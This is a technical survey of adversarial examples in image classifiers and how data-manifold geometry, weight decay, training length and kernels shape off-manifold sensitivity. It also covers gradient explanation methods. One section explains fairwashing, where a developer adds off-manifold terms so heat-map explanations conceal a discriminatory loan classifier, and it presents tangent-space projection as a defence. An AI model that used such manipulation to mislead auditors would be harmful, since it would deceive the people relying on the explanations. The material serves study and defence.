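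On CIFAR-10, they compared a four-layer network trained with weight decay against an adversarially trained network with about 250 times as many parameters. The large network was more accurate under small changes to every pixel, but the small one was more accurate when the changes exceeded about 40 on a scale of 0 to 255. After random swaps of 26% of the pixel values, the small network's accuracy was 63%, against 32% for the large one. Since the two networks also differ in size and architecture, the comparison reveals little about the effect of weight decay. In a fairer comparison, between copies of the small network trained with and without decay, decay usually added a modest 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy under attack for changes of up to 16.

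### Slow learning in low-variance directions

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, propose that a classifier may be vulnerable because training makes too little use of low-variance directions that contain information it needs. They call high-variance directions "on-manifold" and low-variance directions "off-manifold", which widens the usual meaning of the second term. In an example from their 2024 preprint, wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from insects, but the largest insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence or absence of a beak distinguishes the rest.

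Gradient descent learns such features at very different speeds. For squared error, a step of size η multiplies the remaining error in the weight along v by 1 − ηs². Training is stable only if η is less than 2/s_max², where s_max is the largest singular value. With η = 1/s_max², the weight in the direction of greatest variance reaches its correct value in one step. In a direction whose singular value is 100 times smaller, each step removes 0.01% of the error, so halving the error takes about 6,900 steps.

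Haldar and colleagues analyse the same effect for logistic regression and for two-layer networks without activation functions. Each class fills a box. The two boxes overlap in the high-variance directions, where each coordinate has variance σ_high² within a class, but not in the low-variance directions, where it has variance σ_low². The number of steps needed to learn the weights to a given accuracy does not depend on these variances for the high-variance directions, but grows in proportion to (σ_high/σ_low)² for the low-variance directions. The loss first falls quickly to a level set by the overlap, then improves further only as the model slowly learns the low-variance weights. If the overlap is small, this level is low, and training can look finished while the boundary is still close to many examples.

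The analysis probably overstates the slowdown for a feature like the beak, because it uses the variance within each class. How fast gradient descent learns a feature depends on the total spread of the inputs, which includes the gap between the classes. A feature that is 1 for every bird and −1 for every insect has no variance within either class, yet a logistic regression learns it quickly. Slow learning also requires the classes to lie close together in that direction, as they might if they differed only in a faint texture.

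Haldar and colleagues suggest a second-order optimiser as a remedy, because it adjusts the size of each step to the curvature of the loss. For squared error, the curvature along v is s². Newton's method divides the gradient by this curvature and so reaches the right weight in every non-empty direction in one step. The exact calculation takes too much computation for a large network, so they combine Adam with an approximation called KFAC, which estimates the curvature one layer at a time.

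Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 1,000 passes through the data, without adversarial examples. The training loss was close to zero after about ten passes and test accuracy was stable for most of the run, but accuracy under attack kept rising, and it rose faster with KFAC. When an attacker could change each pixel by 0.3 of its range, the KFAC networks reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 3.5% in an earlier result for standard training, and 40% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with Adam alone gave about 60% accuracy under pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, higher than the 47% they cite for an adversarially trained network. They did not run KFAC on CIFAR-10 because they had only one graphics processor.

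These are remarkable figures for standard training, and a weakness in the attack could have inflated them. Projected gradient descent normally follows the gradient of the loss, which shrinks towards zero as a network becomes more confident. Once the correct class's score exceeds the others by about 100, the other classes' probabilities round to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the attack has no gradient to follow. Very long training makes networks more confident, and a faster optimiser does so sooner, so this problem could produce the same pattern as a real gain in robustness. An attack based on the difference between scores would avoid it. Galloway and colleagues increase the size of the perturbation until accuracy drops to chance, which would reveal the problem, because accuracy that stays high under enormous perturbations means the attack is failing.

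With batch normalisation, the gains from longer training disappeared. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the fact that normalised networks tend to learn boundaries at a similar distance from all examples, rather than as far as possible from the closest ones. Another possibility is that normalisation slows the growth of the scores, so the attack keeps working.

### Which data would favour each diagnosis

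The two accounts partly measure different things. Tanay and Griffin consider the average distance to the boundary, while Haldar and colleagues are concerned with the closest examples. A small dataset shows how much this matters. Let 90% of birds lie at (3, 0.5) and 10% at (−1, 0.5), with wing length as the first coordinate and a fainter feature as the second. The insects are mirror images, with 90% at (−3, −0.5) and 10% at (1, −0.5). Three boundaries through the origin give these distances:

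| Weight vector | Error | Distance of the common 90% | Distance of the rare 10% | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5.2, 1), nearest centroid | 10% | 3.04 | Wrong side, by 0.89 | 2.65 |
| (1, 3) | 0% | 1.42 | 0.16 | 1.30 |
| (0, 1), largest margin | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually moves the weights towards those in the last row. This makes the classifier more robust against perturbations of length 0.4, because the last boundary resists all of them and the middle one fails on the rare animals. Against perturbations of length 1, the last boundary fails on every animal, while the first still classifies 90% correctly. Testing at only one perturbation length can therefore make either account look right.

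At any fixed attack size, though, the accounts predict different responses to changes in training:

| Change | If the model overfits low-variance directions | If it learns them too slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Less robust | More robust |
| Stronger weight decay | More robust | Less robust |
| Second-order optimiser, same number of passes | Less robust | More robust |
| Removing low-variance directions from the inputs | More robust, with little loss of accuracy | Less accurate, with little gain in robustness |

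The first two rows are related because gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early leaves small weights in low-variance directions, much as a ridge penalty does. Training for longer therefore resembles weakening the penalty. The experiments with support vector machines, LeNet and the small CIFAR-10 network support the overfitting account. The results with longer training and KFAC support the slow-learning account, provided the robustness survives stronger attacks. The failure of principal component analysis as a defence in practice also supports slow learning, although the directions that remain after the reduction still include some with fairly low variance.

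Comparing easy and difficult pairs of classes does not help decide between the two accounts, because both predict more fragility where high-variance directions fail to separate the classes. The reason for this failure determines whether the target's components in low-variance directions carry over to new data. They do when correctly labelled classes differ in a faint but consistent feature, but not when the components come from mislabelled or corrupted images, like the 5% of pure noise in Tanay and Griffin's example.

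Researchers could check this before training any network. They could compute the principal directions from all the images, split the images into two random halves, and calculate the target's component along each direction in each half. Components that agree in sign and size are signal, and a model that ignores them will be less accurate. If components differ at random between the halves, they are noise, and any weight on them makes the model more sensitive without improving its predictions. In a dataset with both kinds, the best penalty would differ between directions of equal variance, but ridge regression and ordinary weight decay cannot apply such a penalty.

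## Curved data and the limits of the linear argument

A ridge penalty makes a linear model insensitive to perturbations orthogonal to the span of its training inputs. If the data lie on a curved surface, that span can be the whole input space. The penalty then does not rule out sensitivity in any direction, however few intrinsic dimensions the data have.

### A circle spans the whole plane

Place n training inputs evenly around the circle of radius one centred at the origin, with n at least 3, and let the target be the first coordinate, x₁. The inputs span the plane, so P⊥ contains only the zero vector. Here XᵀX is n/2 times the identity matrix, and ridge regression gives

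w = (n/2)/(n/2 + λ) × (1, 0)

At the point (1, 0), the tangent runs along (0, 1). The input gradient is orthogonal to it, so the off-manifold share is 1. At (0, 1) the share is 0, and the average over the circle is 1/2. A larger λ shortens the gradient but does not change the share at any point.

Ridge regression still helps if the circle sits in a larger space. In 100 dimensions, it removes 98 of the 99 off-manifold directions. The number removed equals the ambient dimension minus the dimension of the data's span, and this number can be much smaller than the dimension gap. On the one-dimensional curve (t, t², …, t^d), ridge regression removes none of the d − 1 off-manifold directions once the training set includes d points with distinct, non-zero t, because those points are linearly independent and span the whole space.

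### Gradient penalties and weight decay on a curve

A penalty on the input gradient handles curvature better. Let π(x) be the point on the manifold nearest to x. For a smooth manifold, π is differentiable close to the manifold, and its derivative at a point on the manifold is the orthogonal projection onto the tangent space. So for any smooth model f, f(π(x)) has the same outputs as f on the data, and its gradient there is the tangential part of f's gradient. Replacing f(x) with f(π(x)) lowers the penalty without changing the fit, just as dropping w_⊥ does in ridge regression. On the circle, this replaces x₁ with x₁/‖x‖.

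The argument needs a flexible class of models, and it does not carry over to weight decay, which favours off-manifold sensitivity on the circle.

Suppose a two-layer ReLU network fits x₁ exactly on training inputs that include (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with weight decay on the weights but not on the biases. When the inner and outer weights are rescaled to minimise the penalty, it equals the sum of |aₖ|‖wₖ‖ over the neurons. The output must rise by 2 between (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and neuron k can contribute at most 2|aₖ|‖wₖ‖ to that rise, so the penalty is at least 1. A single neuron, [x₁ + 1]₊ with an output bias of −1, reaches this minimum. Any other network that reaches it has all its neurons aligned with the first axis and active throughout the disc, so it also computes x₁ there. A network with the smallest penalty is therefore as sensitive off the manifold as the linear model.

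### What the representer theorem gives for kernel models

For a kernel model, the representer theorem applies to the transformed inputs. With a ridge penalty, every minimiser has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, x)

where k(xᵢ, x) is the dot product of the two transformed inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2h²)), which makes the model a weighted sum of bumps of width h centred on the training inputs.

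By the theorem, the weight vector has no component orthogonal to the transformed training inputs. An off-manifold change to x can still alter the output, because the resulting change in the transformed input is not usually orthogonal to the transformed training inputs. With the Gaussian kernel, k(xᵢ, x) is positive for every x, so no input is orthogonal to the training inputs after the transformation.

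For flat data, the effect is mild. If x lies in P and u in P⊥, then ‖x + u − xᵢ‖² = ‖x − xᵢ‖² + ‖u‖², and so

f(x + u) = e^(−‖u‖²/(2h²)) f(x)

The gradient at x has no off-manifold part, and the output shrinks towards zero without changing sign. Without an intercept, no perturbation in P⊥ can change the predicted class.

On the circle, the gradient usually has an off-manifold part, which depends on h. Suppose a kernel ridge model learns x₁ from 100 evenly spaced inputs. By symmetry, its coefficients are proportional to the targets, so the penalty only rescales the output. The table gives the output's radial slope at (1, 0), divided by the output there, and the off-manifold share of the squared gradient over the whole circle.

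| Kernel width h | Relative slope at (1, 0) | Off-manifold share |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (nearly linear) | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 5% |
| 0.8 | −0.01 | 0% |
| 0.5 | −0.37 | 12% |
| 0.3 | −0.46 | 18% |

The share is nearly zero at h = 0.8 only because two effects cancel there. All of these models fit the circle equally well after rescaling, so the choice of kernel determines the off-manifold sensitivity.

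### How densely adversarial training must sample

Adversarial training is meant to control a model's behaviour off the manifold by training it on examples from there. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell ask how many training inputs this takes. In their framework, each class has its own k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional space. A classifier withstands every perturbation of length up to ε if it is correct throughout a tube of radius ε around these manifolds.

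The comparison is between a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training input, and an idealised form of adversarial training. The latter guarantees the right label inside a ball around each training input, with a radius of half the distance between the classes, and guarantees nothing outside these balls.

Suppose the classes are two parallel flat patches a distance of 2 apart, so the balls have radius 1. Take a point at height ε above one patch, and let δ be the distance along the patch to the nearest training input. That input is √(ε² + δ²) away from the point, so the point is inside the ball if δ ≤ √(1 − ε²). The nearest-neighbour classifier is correct if that input is closer than the other patch, which is 2 − ε away, and this allows δ up to 2√(1 − ε). Its training inputs can therefore be 2/√(1 + ε) times as far apart, a factor of at least √2.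 In k dimensions, the balls need at least 2^(k/2) times as many inputs, or 1,024 times as many for k = 20.

The ambient dimension doesn't affect that comparison, but it does affect how much volume the balls cover. If a grid of inputs on a two-dimensional patch is just dense enough for the balls to cover the patch, they fill at most a fraction π/d of a tube of the same radius, which is about 3% in 100 dimensions and 0.6% in 500. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that adversarial training covers almost none of the region where it needs to be correct. But volume exaggerates the problem, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional tube lies close to its outer surface. With δ = 0.25 and balls of radius 1, the balls contain every perturbation of length up to 0.97, in any number of dimensions.

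Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on two squares of side 20, with a total of 450, 1,682 or 6,498 training inputs (δ = 1, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively). They trained networks on adversarial perturbations of length up to 1. As the dimension gap grew, smaller perturbations fooled the networks. More training inputs helped, mainly when the gap was small. At the highest density, missing coverage cannot explain errors on perturbations shorter than 0.97, so any such errors mean training failed inside the balls. A nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors, but the two grids of inputs lie directly opposite each other, which places its boundary exactly halfway between the classes.

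In another experiment, they trained networks on two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 points on each and no adversarial examples. Robustness fell steadily as they added dimensions. They also measured how many adversarial perturbations came within 10° of the off-manifold directions. The last column gives the figure for a random direction, which follows from the geometry.

| Dimension gap | Adversarial perturbations within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
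|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | Over 99.9% |

The attacks clearly favour off-manifold directions when the gap is 1 or 10. When it is 500, a random direction would be closer to orthogonal than many of the adversarial ones, so the angle alone is not evidence that they do so here.

On curved data, a ReLU network also needs a more complex decision boundary to be more robust. In the plane, this boundary consists of straight segments. Separating the two circles with a margin of ε on each side takes at least π/arccos((1 + ε)/(3 − ε)) segments, which rounds up to 3 with no margin, 8 for ε = 0.9 and 23 for ε = 0.99.

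On MNIST, nearest-neighbour classification kept 78% accuracy on perturbations that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%. However, those perturbations were designed to fool the network, and an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled that too. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) applies the idea to training networks. It replaces the ball around each training input with its Voronoi cell, the region closer to that input than to any other. When the inputs are dense, these cells extend far in the off-manifold directions. The paper reports state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

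### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Adi Shamir and colleagues, proposes that training shapes the decision boundary in two phases. In a fast "clinging" phase, the boundary moves towards the manifold until the two nearly coincide. In a slower "dimpling" phase, it develops shallow dimples that leave each training example on the correct side. An adversarial perturbation then only has to cross a dimple, which would explain why it is small and looks like noise.

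Suppose a network computes h(x) + cz, where x is the position along a flat manifold, z is the height above it, and c is the gradient in the z direction. The decision boundary is at z = −h(x)/c, so a larger c makes the dimples shallower. Shamir and colleagues argue that networks develop a large c because gentle bends are easier to learn. But if the manifold is at z = 0, c has no effect on the training outputs, so training cannot change it. The dimples may then be shallow because the starting weights were large, as in the theorems for flat subspaces that Odelia Melamed, one of Shamir's co-authors, later proved with other colleagues. That does not explain Shamir and colleagues' illustration with the manifold at z = 0.5, where training can change c.

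They demonstrated both phases with a two-layer network of 4,000 neurons, trained on a line in the plane and on a plane in three dimensions. The learning rate was 0.02 and the weight decay 0.01, so without momentum, a weight with no other updates would halve in about 3,500 steps. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary dropped quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This fits the two phases, although the distance was already small at the start.

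Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders to estimate the tangent spaces for their attacks on real images. The table shows their results converted into off-manifold shares and relative distances.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold share of an unrestricted perturbation | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| Same share for a random direction | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| On-manifold distance ÷ unrestricted distance | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
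| Off-manifold distance ÷ unrestricted distance | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The perturbations are almost entirely off-manifold, but on MNIST and ImageNet slightly less so than random directions. The distances satisfy 1/r² = 1/r_on² + 1/r_off² to within about 2%, so the classifiers are nearly linear at this scale. For a gradient in a random direction, the on-manifold distance would be 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 times the unrestricted one. The large number of off-manifold directions therefore explains most of the difference between the two attacks, even if the networks are not especially sensitive to those directions. Networks with dimpled boundaries could produce these numbers, but so could networks that are about equally sensitive in every direction.

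The tangent spaces are also uncertain, because the autoencoder gives the tangent space at its reconstruction of an image rather than at the image itself. For CIFAR-10, the paper reports an average distance of 7.9 between image and reconstruction, while its figure for the mean squared error implies about 0.55. Both distances are larger than the adversarial perturbations, which measure about 0.3.

The model gives another explanation of the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial images with the target labels. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the other class. The attack moves each image a distance 2ε, to the other side of the boundary. A second network that learns the new labels can separate the shifted images with a boundary close to the first one, and so it also classifies the original images correctly.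 Shamir and colleagues consider this explanation compatible with non-robust features, which they associate with off-manifold directions. They leave open why perturbations often transfer between different networks.

Later measurements support one part of the model and raise doubts about others. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image they found the shortest perturbation that reached the boundary, then the shortest one orthogonal to all the earlier ones, for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, so the boundary is close to the images in many directions, as clinging predicts. But a network with ten classes has only nine boundaries around an image of a given class, and if these were flat, at most nine such directions could reach them. The boundaries must therefore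 bend in off-manifold directions too, which illustrations with a single off-manifold direction cannot show.

Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training moves the boundary further away and makes it flatter. Shamir and colleagues had predicted the greater distance, but they attributed the loss of accuracy to sharper turns at the deeper dimples. The flatter boundaries are evidence against that explanation but do not rule it out, because the sharpest turns could lie between training examples, away from the boundary points where Paiton and colleagues measured curvature.

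### Constant pixels and higher resolution

Adding constant pixels to an image creates off-manifold directions that are known exactly. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted rows and columns of constant pixels between the existing rows and columns of CIFAR-10 images. At a spacing of 2, the added pixels make up three quarters of the enlarged image. The team trained ResNet18 on the original and enlarged images and attacked it by changing pixel values by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

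| | Accuracy without attack | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 90.5% | 0.06% |
| Enlarged images | 95.6% | 0% |
| Enlarged images, inserted pixels reset after the attack | 95.6% | 81.9% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the network becomes more accurate but, in exchange, its loss becomes steep along the inserted pixels. The recovery after the reset shows that changes to these pixels were essential to the attacks, but not that the network is robust to changes in the original pixels. The main attacks move every pixel by the same amount at each step, so they changed the original pixels too, but those changes were chosen to work together with changes to the inserted ones. An attack that holds the inserted pixels fixed would measure how fragile the network still is to changes in the original pixels. The experiment also cannot show a loss of robustness, since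 the ordinary network was already almost always wrong under attack.

Weights left over from initialisation probably do not explain the steepness. In this experiment, the learning rates, momentum and weight decay would shrink a weight that received no other updates to less than 0.01% of its starting value. Weight sharing in the convolutional filters may be the reason, unless the filters' stride matches the spacing of the inserted pixels. If the inserted pixels have a nonzero constant value, they also act as biases that training can use.

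*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) kept the image size fixed and let the attacker change only some of the input dimensions. Using 10,000 ImageNet images, it found that networks remain vulnerable under this restriction, but that the attacker needs a larger perturbation as the share of available dimensions falls. A linear estimate predicts this increase. A random v-dimensional subspace of the n input dimensions contains about v/n of the gradient's squared length, so the distance to the boundary grows by a factor of about √(n/v).

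*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* varied the resolution of the same photographs. As resolution rose, adversarial examples became easier to construct for a range of networks, including some designed for robustness. Forcing a network to choose a particular wrong class took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and the difference narrowed at higher resolution. Meanwhile, the fraction of the input space that each class occupies shrank exponentially.

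That shrinkage undermines the theorem that adversarial examples are inevitable on the unit hypercube when no class has a density above U. Under the theorem, a random member of a class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε with probability at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is over 99%. But a class confined to a tiny region has a very large U, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. The study does not establish whether the greater fragility comes from the interaction of geometry and data or from the networks' architecture.

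### Data geometry and the stability of training

Data geometry also affects which networks gradient descent can settle on. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, study two-layer ReLU networks trained on squared error without an explicit penalty. With learning rate η, gradient descent is unstable where the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η, because each step then overshoots by more than it corrects. Networks below this limit satisfy a bound on a weighted sum over their neurons. Neuron k contributes at most

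|aₖ| × q² × s × √(1 + ‖x̄‖²)

where q is the fraction of training inputs on which it is active, s is its average output on them before the outer weight, and x̄ is their mean. A neuron that is active on very few inputs adds almost nothing, so stability barely restricts it.

On a sphere, this lets a network memorise its training data. Suppose 20 training inputs are evenly spaced around the unit circle, with labels 1 and −1. The neuron [xᵢ·x − 0.951]₊ is active at xᵢ and at no other training input, so 20 such neurons can fit any labels. Together they add at most √2/20, or about 0.07, to the weighted sum. Each neuron's gradient at its own input points along the radius, so the off-manifold share is 1 at every training input, and a step inwards of only 0.049 brings the output to zero. Liang and colleagues prove that on a sphere some networks fit the training data perfectly and still meet the stability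 condition.

Data that fill low-dimensional balls are harder to memorise, because a single neuron cannot cut off a few points near the centre of a ball. For a mixture of m-dimensional balls, Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between training and test error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), up to logarithmic factors, whatever the ambient dimension. This rate is slow, since halving the bound when m = 10 takes about 17 million times as many examples.

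This kind of regularisation does not protect against perturbations orthogonal to the data subspace P, because a neuron's weights in P⊥ affect none of the terms in its contribution. So a network can meet the bound and predict well on new data from P however sensitive it is to perturbations in P⊥.

### What remains unproved for general manifolds

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) covers general curved manifolds. The theory assigns to each point on the manifold the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, and describes how the vulnerable part of the manifold grows as the allowed perturbations get larger. Its scope, which Huang describes as "structural rather than algorithmic", is limited to a given boundary, so it does not predict which boundary a network will learn.

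For gradient penalties, an argument using the projection π shows that removing off-manifold sensitivity is optimal when the model can be any smooth function. There is no proof that gradient descent brings a network close to this optimum. Such a proof could assume a sufficiently wide network and a manifold with a known bound on its curvature, and show that the average squared off-manifold gradient tends to zero as the number of training inputs grows, while the model still fits the labels. It would also have to cover perturbations of some fixed length, not only the gradient at points on the manifold.

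A counterexample would be a smooth manifold and a labelling for which the off-manifold gradient of trained networks stays above a fixed positive value, however many training inputs they receive and however wide they are. With weight decay, the circle is already a counterexample for the network with the smallest penalty, but this has not yet been shown for the network that gradient descent finds.

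## What off-manifold sensitivity does to explanations of a model

An explanation method for image classifiers typically gives each pixel a score for its effect on a prediction and displays the scores as a heat map. Many methods compute the scores from the input gradient. The simplest uses the gradient itself. Input × Gradient multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients averages it along a straight line from a reference image, such as a black one, to the input image, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.

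If most of the gradient points off the manifold, the heat map mostly shows sensitivity to changes that no realistic input undergoes. In the linear model with weights (2, 0, c), the third input is zero throughout the data. If c = 10, the gradient gives the third input five times the score of the first, although the third input has never affected a prediction. Input × Gradient avoids this error only because it multiplies 10 by zero. If the third input were always 1, Input × Gradient would also give it a high score.

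### Same predictions, different explanations

A dishonest developer can also choose the explanation by choosing c. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for any classifier there is another with the same outputs on the data manifold but an almost arbitrary gradient explanation. Both have the same training, validation and test error, so testing on realistic data cannot distinguish them.

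For flat data, let n be a direction orthogonal to the data, so that n·x equals a constant b at every data point. The developer can add any multiple of n·x − b to the classifier's score. This term is zero on the data, but it adds a multiple of n to the gradient. For a curved manifold, the proof adds a similar term near each point and blends these terms smoothly.

Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that uses gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income to decide on loans. Its classifier discriminates heavily against women, with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision.

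| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the original classifier | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient of the altered classifier | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Either gradient, projected onto the data subspace | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

For a man with an income of 1, Input × Gradient on the altered classifier gives scores of 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes. The income and tax scores almost cancel, but on a bar chart they are so large that gender looks irrelevant. The manipulation cannot change gender's own score, because gender varies in the data independently of the other inputs.

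The altered classifier is equivalent to the original only while the tax rate stays at 40%. At 41%, the extra term becomes −10 × income, which outweighs gender for anyone with an income above 0.09. An off-manifold weight therefore has no effect on realistic inputs only while the range of those inputs stays the same.

A ridge penalty would have removed the extra term. The projected weights in the last row are the shortest that give the same outputs for every applicant, so a very weak ridge penalty would select them. Using the penalty keeps an honest developer from accidentally producing misleading explanations, but an auditor can't assume that a dishonest developer did so.

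Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST to match the outputs of existing classifiers while producing a chosen heat map, an image of the number 42. On test images, the altered networks' heat maps had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8 out of 1, and the networks' accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. A single altered network produced misleading heat maps under the gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients methods alike.

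### Projecting explanations onto the tangent space

If two models have the same outputs everywhere on the manifold, their outputs also change in the same way along it. Their gradients therefore have the same tangential part, even if their off-manifold parts differ completely. Anders and colleagues propose projecting each explanation onto the tangent space, which removes the part that the manipulation controls.

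Anders and colleagues estimated tangent spaces in two ways. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they fitted a flat surface to each image's nearest neighbours. The CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for this, so they used an autoencoder, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. After projection, the heat maps of the original and altered networks were similar, and less noisy than before. The researchers had much less success when they trained networks to manipulate the projected explanations directly.

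The accuracy of the projection depends on the estimated tangent space, and different estimates of the manifold disagree considerably. Projection also removes information about how the model responds to small changes that make an input unrealistic, which the raw gradient includes. If a network is vulnerable to off-manifold attacks, projecting its gradient hides the directions that an attacker would use. Even a perfect projection does not show which input features carry the signal, because suppressor variables get weight within the data subspace.

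### Whether aligned gradients make better explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue that an explanation must align with the tangent space to be good. They measured this alignment on a version of MNIST whose 10-dimensional manifold they knew exactly. The table converts their averages into off-manifold shares. These are upper limits, because the average of the squares is at least the square of the average.

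| Explanation | Fraction of length in tangent space | Off-manifold share |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.10 | 99% |
| Gradient, standard training | 0.31 | 90% |
| Input × Gradient, standard training | 0.40 | 84% |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 | 54% |

Even after adversarial training, up to about half of the squared gradient was off-manifold. During standard training, the gradient first became more aligned with the tangent space, then less aligned as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the later decline. Bordt and colleagues also prove that accuracy does not guarantee alignment by constructing a dataset on which a classifier with no test errors has gradients in the tangent space for almost half of the inputs and orthogonal to it for almost half.

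They then asked people to compare heat maps, without telling them what the images were. Participants saw the tangential and orthogonal parts of MNIST explanations, and chose the tangential part as more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons. They never chose the orthogonal part. For CIFAR-10, participants judged whether the gradient or Input × Gradient better highlighted the object, and preferred Input × Gradient by 217 to 36. On average, 0.43 of the length of Input × Gradient was in the tangent space, compared with 0.27 for the gradient, which is only slightly above the 0.22 expected of a random direction in this dataset.

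The study measured how explanations look, which is a poor guide to whether they describe the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random vector in the tangent space also looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the model. They found a similar problem with a common benchmark that deletes the pixels an explanation ranks highest, retrains the network and measures the loss of accuracy. On their MNIST data, a ranking based on the tangent space alone did better than any of the explanations. A ranking can therefore score well because it suits the dataset, even if it doesn't explain the particular network.

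Researchers call gradients that look meaningful to people "perceptually aligned". Such gradients were first noticed in adversarially trained networks, and Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them in networks trained with randomised smoothing. Srinivas and colleagues attribute them to off-manifold robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether aligned gradients make a classifier robust by training classifiers directly to have them. On several datasets and architectures, the resulting networks were substantially more robust to adversarial attacks, and robustness increased with alignment. Adding the same objective to existing adversarial training methods also improved those methods.

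These experiments show that training for aligned gradients can make networks more robust, but an aligned gradient does not guarantee robustness, because it can still be long and the model can still respond strongly to larger off-manifold changes. Anders and colleagues made a gradient look like the number 42, so a developer could presumably make a fragile network's gradient look reassuring.

### Weight decay and the stability of explanations

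A small change to an image can alter the explanation of a model's prediction while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether weight decay reduces this effect. They trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with five strengths of decay. They added Gaussian noise to the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixel range, and measured the correlation between the explanations before and after.

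Stronger decay made the explanations more stable. Accuracy was comparable to that of a network without decay for λ between 5×10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻³, and moderate decay improved it slightly. Accuracy fell sharply when λ was above 10⁻².

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect through curvature. The gradient changes between two points only if the model curves between them, so the change is at most the largest curvature along the path times the path's length. For a two-layer network Σ aₖσ(wₖ·x) with a smooth activation function σ, the curvature is at most

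Σ |aₖ| × ‖wₖ‖² × the largest value of |σ″|

Shrinking the weights lowers this bound. Dombrowski and colleagues also tried a smoother activation function and a direct penalty on curvature. Combining all three methods raised the correlation for gradient explanations from 0.32 to 0.73 at the highest noise level.

A stable explanation can still be misleading. The bank's altered classifier is linear before its final step, so its gradient is the same at every input and the correlation would be 1. The experiment is therefore not evidence that weight decay removed off-manifold sensitivity. Lower off-manifold sensitivity may have contributed to the stability, since random noise is mostly off-manifold and smaller off-manifold weights let it switch fewer neurons on or off. But the network was convolutional, so its first layer probably had no orthogonal weights for decay to remove.

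### Sensitivity inside the network

Each layer of a network takes the previous layer's activations as input, and these also tend to vary in relatively few directions. The question of what a model does off its data manifold therefore arises at every layer.

In *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026) examine how the output depends on a layer's activations, using the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives with one row per output. Each row is a weighted sum of the rows of the next layer's weight matrix. In a fully connected layer, Melamed and colleagues' argument about the first layer therefore also applies. Training changes the weights only within the span of past activations, so any sensitivity outside that span comes from the random initialisation.

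Kang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and applied principal component analysis to its activations. As training went on, a fairly small number of components came to account for much of the Jacobian. But capturing a given share of the Jacobian took substantially more components than capturing the same share of the activations' variance, so the network was quite sensitive to directions in which its activations varied little. Kang and colleagues explain that this happens because activations change during training, so the weights reflect directions that were in use earlier, and because later layers can amplify a direction regardless of its variance. Ridge regression can likewise give a large weight to a low-variance direction.

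The rising alignment also means only that a smaller share of the sensitivity lies outside the span. That share can shrink because the learned weights grow, even if a perturbation outside the span does as much damage as before.

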